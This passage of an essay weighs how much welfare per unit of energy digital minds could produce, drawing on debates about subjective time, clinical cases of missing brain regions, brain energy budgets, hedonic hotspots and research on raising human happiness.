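A smaller mind has shorter signal paths. *Scales* notes that if signal delay sets the limit, shrinking an emulated brain allows a proportionally larger speedup, so a purpose-built mind a tenth as wide could run ten times faster. A purpose-built mind might also produce less heat, because it might need fewer operations. At only a thousand times human speed on H100s, an upload that needed 10^18 operations per subjective second would draw 700 megawatts, while a purpose-built mind that needed 10^15 would draw 700 kilowatts.

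A brain is very parallel. If each neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, a thought that lasts half a second can involve at most about 25 steps in sequence. A designed mind whose thoughts required thousands of sequential steps might use fewer operations than an upload and still have a lower top speed, because adding processors would not reduce the number of steps that must happen in sequence.

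A higher top speed lets a purpose-built mind fit more subjective time into a year, which matters if subjective time is the right thing to count. It doesn't improve welfare per joule, because the energy used per subjective second depends on how many operations the mind needs.

### The case for felt time

Shulman and Bostrom say that subjective time is the correct measure of the wellbeing gained from a longer life. They cite *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, which also raised the question of punishment. The blog post *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020) explains that the just sentence for an AI that thinks very fast could be seconds or years long, depending on whether subjective or objective time counts.

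The post argues that felt time counts because two experiences that are exactly alike from the inside are equally good or bad for whoever has them. A five-minute pain may feel exactly like a ten-minute pain in a mind running at half the speed, and the two would then be equally bad.

Mogensen states this argument more fully in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025) and rejects it. In the paper's example, probes record everything that happens in Simone's nervous system, and after her death engineers use the recording to simulate her life several times. One run takes less than an hour and another takes decades. Each simulated Simone has the same experiences in the same order and can't tell how fast she is running. Many people therefore conclude that every run contains the same amount of welfare.

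Pruss (2016), in *Pleasure and pain are discrete*, shows that this conclusion leads to a puzzle. Alice feels one unchanging pleasure for an hour. Bob has the same hour twice in a row. Chuck has Bob's stream of experience at double speed, so he lives for only an hour. If the inner stream determines how good a life is, Chuck's life contains as much pleasure as Bob's and twice as much as Alice's. Yet Alice and Chuck both feel an unchanging pleasure for exactly one hour, and it is hard to say what Chuck has more of. As his title suggests, Pruss responds by treating pleasure as coming in separate units. In a later post, Pruss (2020) proposes that pleasures always take up an interval, so there is no pleasure at an instant.

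### Mogensen's case against it

Mogensen argues that felt duration can't be a belief about how much time has passed, because someone who suffers for six minutes and believes it was five is no better off for the mistake. He then considers two theories of what it is and argues that neither makes felt duration important in itself.

According to one theory, time seems slow when people's thoughts speed up relative to events around them. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour said the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, though it took seconds. Mogensen finds the theory plausible as psychology but sees no reason why a pain should be worse merely because the sufferer's other thoughts move faster while it lasts. Faster thoughts might make the pain more intense, but that would be a separate matter.

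The other theory divides experience into frames, like a film, and holds that an event feels longer when it contains more of them. The only general reason Mogensen can find for the number of frames to matter is that there might be unconscious gaps between them. If each frame lasts x milliseconds and each gap y milliseconds, packing the frames together can make a pain at most 1 + y/x times as bad. If frames and gaps are equally long, the limit is a factor of 2. For a millionfold speedup to make pain a million times as bad, ordinary people would have to be conscious for only a millionth of their waking lives. Even then, the pain would be worse because it filled more clock time.

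Mogensen responds to the argument from Simone by describing a mind that has almost no memory and feels one constant pain for a second. If the pain lasts two seconds instead, every moment of it feels exactly like a moment of the shorter pain. The two pains are indistinguishable in that sense, but the longer one is surely worse. He also rejects the argument that a simulation's speed can't matter because the same computation occurs at any speed. Standard models of computation leave out time, but experience takes time, so he thinks the models must be incomplete.

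### Replies

In a comment on the 2023 working paper, Michael dropped the appeal to computation. He imagined two identical brains undergoing the same physical events, one at twice the speed, and thought any plausible theory should give their experiences equal hedonistic value. Mogensen answered that this still relies on a model that leaves out time, but granted he had no positive argument against Michael's judgement.

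Another commenter, on Mogensen's summary *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, pointed out that lowering a processor's clock speed lengthens the wait between steps but doesn't slow the signals crossing the chip. If nothing happens during the wait, it seems to matter no more than a period of unconsciousness.

*Draft Amnesty Week Response to Mogenson on Subjective Time*, an outline of a master's thesis, defends the theory about the speed of thought. It argues that wellbeing matters because it is good for a subject, and that the subject is partly the stream of thought that interprets the experience, so more of that stream means more wellbeing for someone. People who see welfare as a quantity of feeling, regardless of who has it, will probably not accept this.

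Mogensen makes a good case that the feeling of slow time has no value in itself. His case is weaker against the view that welfare depends on how much processing a mind does. On that view, two seconds of pain can still be worse than one in the same mind at the same speed, because the longer pain involves twice as much processing. Mogensen objects that a continuous mind would have no separate steps to count, but a mind on a digital computer has them. It is harder to say which steps matter for welfare, since a designer could split one step into a thousand without obviously creating more experience.

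He thinks there is a 10 to 30% chance that animals differ in their rate of experience in a morally relevant way. Jason Schukraft, who wrote a 2020 report on the subject for Rethink Priorities, had put the chance at 70%. Mogensen and colleagues disagree about whether felt time counts, but all of them give at least modest credence to the view that it does.

The dispute matters less if welfare consists in satisfied desires. Michael suggested that if someone wants to marry and have children, experiencing life at twice the rate doesn't double what they gain from doing so.

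### What each answer does to efficiency

The table uses the mind that needs 10^15 operations per subjective second and counts only the energy those operations use. It sets welfare per joule to 1 at human speed.

| Speed compared with a human | Power on H100s | Welfare per joule if felt time counts | Welfare per joule if clock time counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | 0.7 watts | 1 | 1,000 |
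| Human speed | 700 watts | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 times | 700 kilowatts | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1 million times | 700 megawatts | 1 | 0.000001 |

If welfare is measured in clock time, running a mind faster uses more energy without adding welfare. Mogensen concludes that people should give much less weight to the welfare of fast digital minds, and that this could greatly reduce estimates of how much digital minds will add to total welfare. But a total utilitarian who measured welfare in clock time could run digital minds slowly. At a thousandth of human speed, the mind in the table would use 0.7 watts, less than a twentieth of a brain's power, and have as much welfare per calendar year as it would at human speed, so present chips would already produce more welfare per unit of energy than the brain.

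This becomes absurd at the limit. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* quotes Shiller, who asks what happens if someone pauses a computation for 1,000 years in the middle of an experience. If the experience stretches to fill the pause, a mind stopped in a moment of bliss gains a thousand years of welfare for almost no energy. If it doesn't, a defender of clock time has to explain why a very slow mind, which is idle nearly all the time, differs from a paused one. One possible answer comes from O'Ritchie and Klein, who treat correct timing as part of some computations. A mind that ran too slowly would then be running the wrong computation. That would limit how much energy slowing down could save, but it might also mean that an upload running at a thousand times human speed has no human experience.

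Counting felt time instead of clock time doesn't change the efficiency ratio between uploads and purpose-built minds if both run at the same speed and operations use most of the energy. If clock time counts and minds can run very slowly, most of the energy goes into keeping each mind's memory intact, because operations use hardly any. The mind with less to store would then be more efficient. A purpose-built mind could do without most of a lifetime's memories, but an upload that gave them up would lose much of what makes it a particular person.

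## Anatomical and clinical evidence on how much of the brain welfare needs

Shulman and Bostrom argue that even if human brains were the best size for producing awareness, they might still have the wrong structure. Much of the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, handles high-resolution vision, yet people with blurry sight or no sight seem just as aware as people with perfect eyesight. If Shulman and Bostrom are right, large parts of the brain are not needed for awareness.

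Blindness shows that a mind can do well without sight, but it is weaker evidence that a mind can do well without the visual cortex. Most of the roughly 43 million blind people have damaged eyes or optic nerves but an intact visual cortex. In people who lose their sight early in life, that cortex takes on other functions, such as reading Braille by touch. When Wanet-Defalque and colleagues scanned early-blind volunteers in 1988, they found that the visual cortex was at least as active as in sighted people.

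The case of a patient known as T.N. comes closer to testing the claim. Two strokes destroyed his primary visual cortex on both sides, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, and left him blind. Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues reported in 2008 that he could still walk down a cluttered corridor without hitting anything. He was plainly still conscious, but he is only one patient, and the brain has many other visual areas.

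### Life without a cerebellum

The cerebellum, which sits beneath the back of the cortex and helps coordinate movement, holds about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. The 86 billion figure is uncertain, because it comes from four male brains and a later study of five female brains found an average total of 67 billion (Goriely 2024, *Eighty-six billion and counting*). With either total, the cerebellum seems to hold most of the brain's neurons, and a few people are born without one.

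*A new case of complete primary cerebellar agenesis* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) describes a woman of 24 whose scans showed no cerebellar tissue. She first stood unaided at 4 and walked at 7, and nobody could understand her speech until she was 6. As an adult she walked unsteadily and slurred her words, and the doctors judged that she had a mild mental impairment. But she understood and used language, and she was married with a daughter. Yu and colleagues counted her as the ninth living case on record. Only one of the nine had a completely normal neurological examination.

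Wu, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Absence of associative motor learning and impaired time perception*, put the count at eleven and tested a 26-year-old woman, apparently the same patient. After a week of training, she still hadn't learned to blink at a signal, which most people learn quickly. She also misjudged intervals both shorter and longer than a second.

In two older cases, nearly all of the cerebellum was missing. H.C., who died in 1939 aged 76, had worked as a manual labourer. Anatomists in Cambridge passed on a story that he had moved normally, but *Life without a cerebellum* (Lemon and Edgley, 2010) cites a neurologist's report that he had slurred speech, a squint and trouble walking, though some of this may date from his last years. H.K., a woman of 59, learned of her condition from a scan after she suddenly lost her hearing. She worked in an electronics workshop but had never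 learned to read or write, and tests found mild to moderate problems with memory, planning and attention.

The cerebellum may also matter for mood. Costanzo, Zanni and colleagues (2022), in *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants*, followed a girl with very little cerebellum for ten years. She developed anxiety and social problems at 11, and by 15 she was much worse and taking an antipsychotic. Her cortex was also malformed, and she had rare variants of a gene associated with psychiatric problems, so the missing cerebellum may not be the cause. But Schmahmann and Sherman reported in 1998 that some adults with cerebellar damage became emotionally flat.

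Doctors recorded gait, speech, scans and IQ, but none of these reports includes a measure of how happy the patient was. One woman without a cerebellum has married and raised a child, which is good evidence that she is aware and has relationships. But nobody seems to have asked whether her life feels as good to her as it would have with a whole brain.

### Half a cortex, and almost none

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy with hemispherectomy, which removes or disconnects the cortex on one side of the brain. Pulsifer and colleagues (2004) studied 71 children who had the operation at Johns Hopkins Hospital. Most stopped having seizures, and most of those who took intelligence tests before and after surgery scored about the same both times. Patients usually lose fine control of one hand and half of their field of view. Kliemann and colleagues (2019) scanned six adults who had lost a hemisphere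 in childhood. The remaining hemisphere contained the same networks as an intact brain, with stronger connections between them.

So half a cortex can support a person with language, memories and friends. In many of these children, though, disease had damaged the other half long before the operation, giving the healthy side time to take over its work. The extra connections between networks suggest that the surviving half does more than it would in a whole brain. A designer estimating how much cortex a person needs therefore can't assume that the other half was idle.

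Children with hydranencephaly are born with fluid where most of the cortex should be. Björn Merker spent a week with five of them, aged 10 months to 5 years, and described them in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007). They smiled and laughed, arched their backs or cried when something upset them, and preferred particular people, toys and tunes. Merker concluded that the upper brainstem can support a basic form of consciousness. In 1999, Shewmon and colleagues had reported similar behaviour in four children aged 5 to 17 with little or no cortex.

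Critics raised two main objections. The first is that most of these children have small remnants of cortex, which might produce whatever experience they have. Merker pointed out that the remnants often lie in visual areas and the auditory cortex is usually missing, yet the children tend to hear better than they see. The surviving cortex therefore doesn't seem to explain what they can do.

The second objection is harder to answer, because smiling and crying may not require any feeling. Newborns without a forebrain also grimace at bitter tastes. A child's fondness for one tune looks less like a reflex, since the child must have learned it, but some learning happens without awareness. In a commentary on Merker's paper, Anton Coenen asked what kind of consciousness these children would have, if they have any. The children cannot report what they feel. These cases matter most to a hedonist, because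 if the children feel pleasure when they laugh, pleasure can occur with almost no cortex.

### Where the brain's energy goes

The cerebellum has 80% of the human brain's neurons but uses only an estimated 13% of its energy. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, combined neuron counts with measurements of glucose use in six species, from mice to humans. On average, a neuron in the cortex used about 17 times as much glousose as one in the cerebellum. At the average rate for cerebellar neurons, the 69 billion in a human brain would use about 60 of the 468 micromoles of glucose that the whole brain uses each minute.

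The difference comes mostly from the type of cell. Nearly all cerebellar neurons are granule cells, which are tiny and receive only about four inputs each, while a typical cortical neuron has thousands of synapses. Sending signals across synapses is one of the brain's largest uses of energy.

*Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) puts the cortex's power use at 4.4 watts, or 46% of the 9.6 watts available to brain cells after losses in converting glucose. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026) cites Levy and Calvert's estimates of 3.09 watts for the cortex's grey matter, which contains its neurons and most of their synapses, and 1.85 watts for white matter, the long-distance wiring. On these estimates, white matter uses about 60% as much energy as the cortex's grey matter.

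| Part of the brain | Share of neurons | Share of energy |
|---|---|---|
| Grey matter of the cortex | 19% | 46% |
| White matter | Almost none | 28% |
| Cerebellum | 80% | 13% |
| Brainstem and other deep structures | 1% | 13% |

The last row is the remainder, so it includes the errors in the others. The cerebellum's share is also uncertain. Howarth and colleagues' figures, cited in *Impact of Inhibition of Glutamine and Alanine Transport*, imply that a gram of cerebellar cortex uses about 60% as much energy as a gram of cerebral cortex. Brain scans give conflicting results. *Oxygen extraction fraction is not uniform in human brain* notes that the cerebellum uses less glucose than the cortex but more oxygen, which is odd because the brain uses oxygen to burn glucose. But the cerebellum has only about a tenth of the brain's mass, so even if it used twice as much energy per gram as the rest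 of the brain, its share would be less than a fifth.

### Signalling and housekeeping

Neurons also use energy to stay alive. Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, report that about 45% of the brain's energy use is not directly for signalling. They blocked one process at a time in slices of young rat brain and measured the fall in oxygen use. Rebuilding the two kinds of protein scaffolding that hold cells in shape accounted for 25% and 22% of the total, and making fats for about 18%. Making proteins used too little oxygen to measure. These are shares of what a quiet slice uses, and a working brain also uses energy for signalling.

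Other estimates of housekeeping are lower. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* gives a ratio of one part non-signalling to four parts signalling, so housekeeping is 20% of the total. The estimates cited in *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity* are about 40% for housekeeping, 44% for synapses and 16% for spikes, but they count maintaining a resting neuron's membrane charge as housekeeping. The estimates therefore differ partly because they include different things in housekeeping.

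If housekeeping takes between 20% and 45% of a brain's energy, moving to a computer saves that energy for every human-derived mind, because a chip has no cell structures to rebuild. This saving is part of the gain from changing substrate, though chips need upkeep of their own, such as cooling.

Much of the brain's signalling continues whatever the person is doing. Marcus Raichle writes in *The restless brain* that a task often raises the brain's energy use by less than 5% above the resting level. Nobody knows how much of a person's inner life depends on the resting activity, so a designer can't assume that it is idling and could be cut. People at rest daydream, remember and worry, and much of their happiness or misery happens then.

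### What pruning an upload would save

If removing a part that uses a share x of the energy leaves welfare unchanged, welfare per joule rises by a factor of 1/(1 − x). For the cerebellum, x is 0.13, so the factor is about 1.15.

David Van Essen estimates that about a quarter of the human cortex is mainly visual. Suppose it uses a quarter of the energy that goes to the cortex and its white matter. That may be slightly low, since *Correspondence between cerebral glucose metabolism and BOLD reveals relative power and cost* (Shokri-Kojori, Tomasi and colleagues, 2019) found that one of the visual networks ranks among the highest for energy use and activity combined. The cuts below are successive, and each also removes the corresponding white matter.

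| Cut | Energy saved | Energy left | Total gain in welfare per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebellum | 13% | 87% | 1.15 times |
| Visual cortex | 18.5% | 68.5% | 1.5 times |
| Half of the remaining cortex | 28% | 41% | 2.5 times |
| The other half | 28% | 13% | 7.7 times |

The first three cuts together would make an upload about two and a half times as efficient. If the ideal purpose-built mind were just an upload with these cuts, the ratio r of an ordinary upload's efficiency to that mind's would be 0.41. The last cut depends on Merker being right and on the children he met having as much welfare as anyone else. Including it lowers r to 0.13. Even that saving is small compared with the thousandfold overhead that copying neurons instead of functions might add.

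These figures are generous, because nobody has lived with the first three cuts combined. A person born without a cerebellum has a whole cortex to compensate with, and a child who loses one hemisphere still has the other. People can sometimes live without either one of two parts but not without both, as with kidneys.

Lemon and Edgley note that people who never had a cerebellum are much less impaired than adults who suddenly lose theirs, presumably because the developing brain adapts. Deleting the cerebellum from an upload of an adult would be like sudden loss in adulthood, so engineers would have to either wait while the upload relearned how to move and speak or supply a short program that did the cerebellum's job.

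The known cases may also be unusual. Yu and colleagues say that many children with cerebellar agenesis die young and that doctors usually discover the condition at autopsy, so the living adults in the literature could have fared better than most people with the condition. But people who manage well have little reason to get a brain scan, so some of them may never have been diagnosed. With eleven living cases, it is hard to tell which bias is larger.

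Energy use in a living brain is also an imperfect guide to how much computation an emulation needs. If most of an emulation's operations go into updating each neuron at every time step, removing the cerebellum eliminates 80% of them and makes the upload five times as efficient. Removing the cortex as well would leave only about 1% of the neurons and make the upload roughly a hundred times as efficient. If most operations go into synapses, glucose use is a better guide, because synaptic activity accounts for much of it. The figures in the table therefore set a limit only for emulations whose operations go mostly into synapses.

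The calculation assumes that the removed parts contributed nothing to welfare. But a sighted person gets some pleasure from seeing, and if a larger mind has a greater amount of experience, halving the cortex could reduce welfare as well as energy use.

### Circuits that generate pleasure

A hedonist might hope to save much more by keeping only the tissue that produces pleasure. Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach describe several small "hedonic hotspots", found mostly in rats. When researchers inject an opioid drug into one of these hotspots, the rat licks its lips at a sweet taste far more often than usual. Human babies make similar movements when they taste sugar, and researchers take the movements in both species as a sign of liking.

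Hotspots in the rat are about a cubic millimetre each. Researchers have found them in the nucleus accumbens and the ventral pallidum, two structures deep in the forebrain, and also in the brainstem and parts of the cortex. If hotspot size is proportional to brain size, a human hotspot would be about a cubic centimetre.

Pleasure is only one part of what people call reward. Berridge separates liking something from wanting it, and finds that dopamine mainly drives wanting. Someone who tried to make hedonium by carelessly simulating "reward circuitry" could therefore produce a mind that craves intensely but enjoys nothing.

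The small size of the hotspots doesn't show that a small circuit would feel anything by itself, because the injections went into whole, living brains. Similarly, a stroke of a few cubic centimetres in the brainstem can put someone in a coma, but nobody infers that this tissue would be conscious on its own. A small injection into a hotspot may change the activity of a much larger system, and the pleasure may depend on that system. There is some evidence for this. The two forebrain hotspots have to respond together before either can increase liking, and activity in regions that normally produce pleasure can become unpleasant when an animal feels threatened. Rats also still lick when their forebrain has been cut off from the brainstem, so the licking, like the children's smiles, may not reflect felt pleasure.

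Even so, the possible saving is large. If a human has five hotspots of one cubic centimetre each, they take up about a 300th of a brain of roughly 1,500 cubic centimetres. In cats and monkeys, some of the brain's emotional structures use about half as much energy as the cortex, according to *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences* (2007), so it is reasonable to guess that the hotspots use roughly an average amount for their size. Running them alone would then take about a 300th of the brain's energy.

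The hotspots would need something to make the pleasure conscious, and theories of consciousness disagree widely about how small that could be. If it used almost no energy, the gain in welfare per joule would stay near 300-fold. If it used 1% of the brain's energy, the gain would fall to about 75-fold, and if it required all of the brainstem and other deep structures, the gain would be less than 8-fold. The estimate therefore depends much more on the size of the smallest conscious system than on the size of the hotspots.

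All three figures assume that the hotspots generate pleasure rather than trigger it elsewhere, that the pleasure would be just as strong without anything to enjoy or anyone to remember it, and that pleasure is all that matters. Any gain this large would apply to purpose-built minds, because a copy of only the remaining tissue wouldn't be an upload of anyone.

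## Evidence on how far human happiness could be raised

Removing parts of a brain saves energy, but getting better experiences from the same tissue also raises welfare per joule. An evolved mind's experiences are limited by its usual mood, to which it tends to return, and by its hedonic range, the span from its worst possible experience to its best. Drugs or genetic changes might raise a person's usual mood without extending the range. If most of the possible improvement lies within the human range, enhanced humans and uploads could have it too. Minds designed from scratch would have a clear advantage only if they could feel pleasures beyond the human maximum.

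### Where people usually sit

Most people in rich countries already say their lives are good. *Living happily ever after* (De Vries, Middeldorp and Bartels, 2026) studied 16,030 members of the Netherlands Twin Register who had answered at least four surveys over 8 to 20 years. They rated their lives 7.78 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.86, on a scale from 1 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best). Depending on the cut-off for a low rating, between 82% and 93% of them never gave one. If the scale is taken at face value, the average person can gain only about 2.2 more points.

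Researchers can estimate how much of the variation in such ratings comes from genes by comparing twins. Identical twins share nearly all their genes and fraternal twins share about half, so if identical twins' ratings are more alike, genes are the likely reason. In the simplest version, the share of variation due to genes, called heritability, is twice the difference between the correlation for identical twins and the correlation for fraternal twins. For example, if the correlations are 0.38 and 0.20, heritability is 36%.

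That is also the average heritability of wellbeing that Bartels (2015) calculated in *Genetics of Wellbeing and Its Components*, from samples totalling 55,974 people. For life satisfaction alone, the average was 32%, from 47,750 people. The 30 studies she reviewed gave estimates from 0 to 64%. *Genetics, personality and wellbeing* cites another meta-analysis, of more than 30,000 twins, with an average of 40%, and stresses that heritability varies with age, culture and the survey questions used.

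Genes explain more of the variation in people's long-run wellbeing than in the wellbeing they report on a given day. *Swedish Well-Being* reports a heritability of 60 to 70% for the part of wellbeing that stays stable over a lifetime. De Vries and colleagues estimated the heritability of never having had a lapse in mental health or wellbeing at 46 to 61%.

Heritability describes differences among people in their present circumstances, so it sets no upper limit on anyone's happiness. But it allows a rough estimate of how much better genes could raise happiness. If 36% of the variance in the Dutch ratings is genetic, the genetic part has a standard deviation of 0.6 × 0.86, or about half a point. Someone three standard deviations above the genetic average, roughly one person in 740, would have an expected rating of 9.3. With a heritability of 65%, the figure would be nearly 9.9. If the effects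 of genes add up, a rare combination of ordinary human genes might therefore raise someone most of the way from the average rating to the top of the scale.

### Whether gains last

According to the theory of the hedonic treadmill, people return to a personal set point of happiness after good and bad events. The best-known evidence is a 1978 study in which Philip Brickman and colleagues compared 22 lottery winners, 29 people with paralysis from accidents and 22 controls. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00, the controls at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96. The winners' ratings fit the theory, but the accident victims were nearly a point below the controls. The study also compared different people at one time, so it could not show anyone adapting, though writers often cite it as proof that people adapt to anything.

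Later researchers followed the same people for years. *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?* quotes a review by Ed Diener and colleagues, who found that people adapted completely to marriage but not to unemployment or severe disability. In 2007, Richard Lucas used two large national panels and found that disability lowered life satisfaction by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations, with little recovery afterwards. *Resilience, Life Events, and Well-Being During Midlife* reports that widowed people take about seven years to recover and that some may never recover fully.

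A meta-analysis summarised in *Repeated Bereavement Takes Its Toll on Subjective Well-Being* found the same imbalance. The losses from bereavement, divorce and unemployment lasted, while the gains from marriage and childbirth faded. This is roughly what we would expect from a mind that evolved to keep striving. But these findings are weak evidence of a general rule, because losing a job and getting married differ in many ways other than one being bad and the other good. Experiments that repeatedly show people the same pleasant or unpleasant pictures are a cleaner test, but *Letting Go of the Negative, Holding on to the Positive?* (2025) judges their results inconclusive. Only one of the studies it reviews found that people got used to pleasant pictures significantly faster than unpleasant ones.

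Life events in general explain little of the difference in happiness between people. *Genetic and environmental correlations between subjective wellbeing and experience of life events* found that, among roughly 9,200 adolescents, happiness correlated at 0.12 with positive events and −0.10 with negative ones, so each accounted for 1 to 1.5% of the variance.

Deliberate training does not do much better. *Will Happiness-Trainings Make Us Happier?* reports average gains of about 0.34 standard deviations in two meta-analyses, and only 0.1 in a reanalysis that corrected for small samples. In the Dutch ratings, those gains would equal 0.1 to 0.3 points. To raise happiness much more, enhancement will probably have to change the biology that sets people's usual mood.

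### A woman with little pain or anxiety

Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, may show what raising human happiness would look like. At 66 she had a hand operation that is normally very painful, and needed nothing stronger than paracetamol afterwards. Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019) describe her, without naming her, in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient*. She had often noticed burns only when she smelled her burning flesh, and eating very hot chillies gave her a "pleasant glow". She scored 0, the lowest possible score, on standard questionnaires for both anxiety and depression. She said she never panicked, even in a recent car accident.

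Habib and colleagues traced this to two genetic changes. One is a common variant of the gene FAAH, whose enzyme breaks down anandamide, a molecule that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. The other is a deletion of about 8,000 DNA letters in a neighbouring gene, which they named FAAH-OUT. Her blood anandamide was 70% above the average of four controls, and her levels of two related molecules were roughly triple theirs. Her son has the deletion but not the common variant, and is only partly insensitive to pain.

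In *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (2023), Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues then tested whether the missing stretch of DNA could be responsible. When they deleted it from one copy of the chromosome in human kidney cells, the cells made about half as much FAAH transcript, the RNA from which they build the enzyme. The deletion removes an element that boosts FAAH's activity. It also lets chemical tags build up on the gene's switch, which shuts the gene down. Skin cells from Cameron showed changes in a wider network of genes.

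The laboratory work is good evidence that the deletion lowers FAAH activity, but weaker evidence about happiness. A depression score of 0 means an absence of symptoms, not a high level of pleasure, and the only direct evidence of her mood is her doctors' description of her as happy and optimistic. She is also only one person, and she may have been cheerful for other reasons. The common variant seems to affect pain in many people. *FAAH rs324420 Polymorphism* describes a study of about 900 women in which the 72 with two copies were less sensitive to cold, but the study did not concern mood.

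Cameron's condition also has drawbacks. She has scars on her arms and hands, she often forgets words in mid-sentence, and one of her hips deteriorated badly without hurting. Drugs that block FAAH have so far failed to reproduce the benefits. One did not relieve arthritis pain in a randomised trial, and another caused a fatal brain reaction, which researchers later attributed to its effects on proteins other than FAAH. A lifelong genetic change may have effects that a drug taken in adulthood cannot. Still, Cameron married, raised two children and reached her late sixties in good health, so people evidently can live well without the usual amount of pain and fear.

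### Gradients of bliss

Shulman and Bostrom credit the philosopher David Pearce with proposing in 1995 that engineers could make biological minds run on "gradients of bliss" instead of the full span from agony to pleasure. Such a person would still feel worse after touching a hot stove than after eating a good meal, but even the worse feeling would be pleasant. Pain guides behaviour by being worse than the alternatives, and in Pearce's view a feeling can do this without being unpleasant.

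Suppose a simple learning agent lives for T steps and tries to maximise the sum of its rewards, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T. Adding a constant c to every reward changes the sum by c × T whatever the agent does, so the agent ranks its options as before, even if c is large enough to make every reward positive. This holds only if the agent's lifespan is fixed. If it could prolong its life, a positive c would give it an extra reason to do so, which seems harmless enough in a person.

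The same result also supports a functionalist objection. If only a number has changed, and the agent's behaviour and internal processing are otherwise the same, a functionalist has no reason to think that it feels any better. A person who screamed, pulled away and begged for help would presumably be in pain, even if an engineer had switched the signal from negative to positive. Changing how injury feels therefore requires changing its effects in the mind, which can be dangerous. People might hurt themselves if nursing a wound felt delightful, or ignore an injury that felt only slightly less good than health, as Cameron ignored her burns.

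This makes the complete abolition of pain doubtful, but much of Pearce's proposal remains plausible. People with very different usual moods hold down jobs, raise families and avoid danger, so the level of mood can vary a good deal without ruining its function. Raising mood would probably take little extra energy, since a brain at work uses little more than a brain at rest. If a change doubled someone's average welfare and increased their brain's energy use by 5%, welfare per joule of brain energy would be about 1.9 times as high. Raising mood also need not threaten identity in the way heavier editing might.

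Uploads and biological humans could both live as Pearce proposes. His proposal is therefore the strongest reason to think that humans could get much of the hedonic improvement that Shulman and Bostrom expect in new minds.

### How much better the best moments are

How far happiness could rise above that of an ordinary life depends on how much better a 10 is than an 8 on a happiness scale. In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) propose that the most intense pleasures and pains are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest, and common enough to matter. On the rival view, which they call constrained valence, either the ratio is at most 10 or experiences beyond that ratio are too rare to matter.

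Researchers surveyed people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and had 97 adults left after removing likely bots. Each described their most and second most intense pleasures, rated both on a slider from 0 to 10, and said how many times as intense the greater one had been. They answered the same questions about pain. The median ratio was 2 for both pleasure and pain. If intensity halved with each step down a ranking of experiences, seven steps would span more than a hundredfold range.

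On the sliders, however, the median score was 9.6 for the most intense pleasure and 8.5 for the next, which implies a ratio of about 1.1. Of the 64 people with usable answers to both questions about pleasure, 88% described a larger ratio than their own scores implied. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that people use the scale roughly evenly up to about 8, then have to squeeze a wide range of feelings into the last two points.

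The inference from these answers to a hundredfold range is weak, because the gap between someone's best and second-best experience is likely to be unusually large. In a Pareto distribution, a standard heavy-tailed shape, a typical ratio of 2 between the best and second-best experiences goes with a ratio of about 1.4 between the second and third, and 1.3 between the third and fourth. Spanning a factor of 100 would then take more than fifty steps, rather than the seven needed if every ratio were 2. Most adults have had more than fifty memorable experiences, so the hypothesis could still be true, but the survey supports it less strongly than the seven-step calculation suggests.

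Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also simulated people who remembered 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences. In all three cases, the survey answers fitted a heavy-tailed distribution better than a normal one. But they first rescaled every set of ratios to run from 0 to 1, so they compared only the shape of the answers, not their size. A few people who exaggerate would produce much the same shape. One person described their best pleasure as 99 times as intense as the next, which helps explain why the mean ratio was 5 or 6 when the median was 2.

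About a dozen people scored their second most intense experience higher than their most intense one, which suggests that numbers may not be a natural way to describe feelings. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy present the survey as a pilot and recommend a larger one. They also cite specialist pain scales that support a wide range. Justin Schmidt, who rated insect stings by letting insects sting him, thought each point on his scale was about ten times as painful as the point below. His judgement was considered and drew on rare experience, but it is only one person's.

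There is some evidence that people use evenly spaced scales. In a pilot by the Happier Lives Institute, 56% of people said they did so when rating their lives. Both findings could be right if the kink affects only the top of the scale, which few people ever reach. There is also an evolutionary reason to expect a narrow range of feeling, since intense feelings probably use energy and a brain needs only enough feeling to choose well. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reply that the range must be wide enough for the rare occasions when many good or bad things happen together.

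If they are right, human brains can already produce states far better than ordinary life. Enhancement could then achieve much more, provided that people could stay in such states and still function. The case for designing new minds would also be weaker, because humans could attain more of the possible improvement.

### Why pain may be stronger than pleasure

Shulman and Bostrom expect the worst human suffering to be more intense than the greatest pleasure, because an animal can lose reproductive prospects much faster than it can gain them. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of reproducing again, while no meal or sex act can improve its prospects nearly as much in the same time.

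Invented numbers show how large the difference could be. Suppose a young adult can expect to have two more children, and ten seconds in a fire carries a 50% risk of death. The expected loss is one child, or 0.1 children per second. If ten minutes of sex carries a 3% chance of conception, the expected gain is 0.00005 children per second, so the loss per second is 2,000 times larger. The intensity of feelings needn't be proportional to these stakes, since a pain only has to be strong enough to override other motives. But there was still more selection pressure to make burns unbearable than to make pleasures overwhelming.

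Magnus Vinding's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2022) argues against Shulman, but it rejects the objection that the winners in evolution win big, since a powerful man can have dozens of children. Vinding replies that a man gains dozens of children through many separate events but can lose them all in one.

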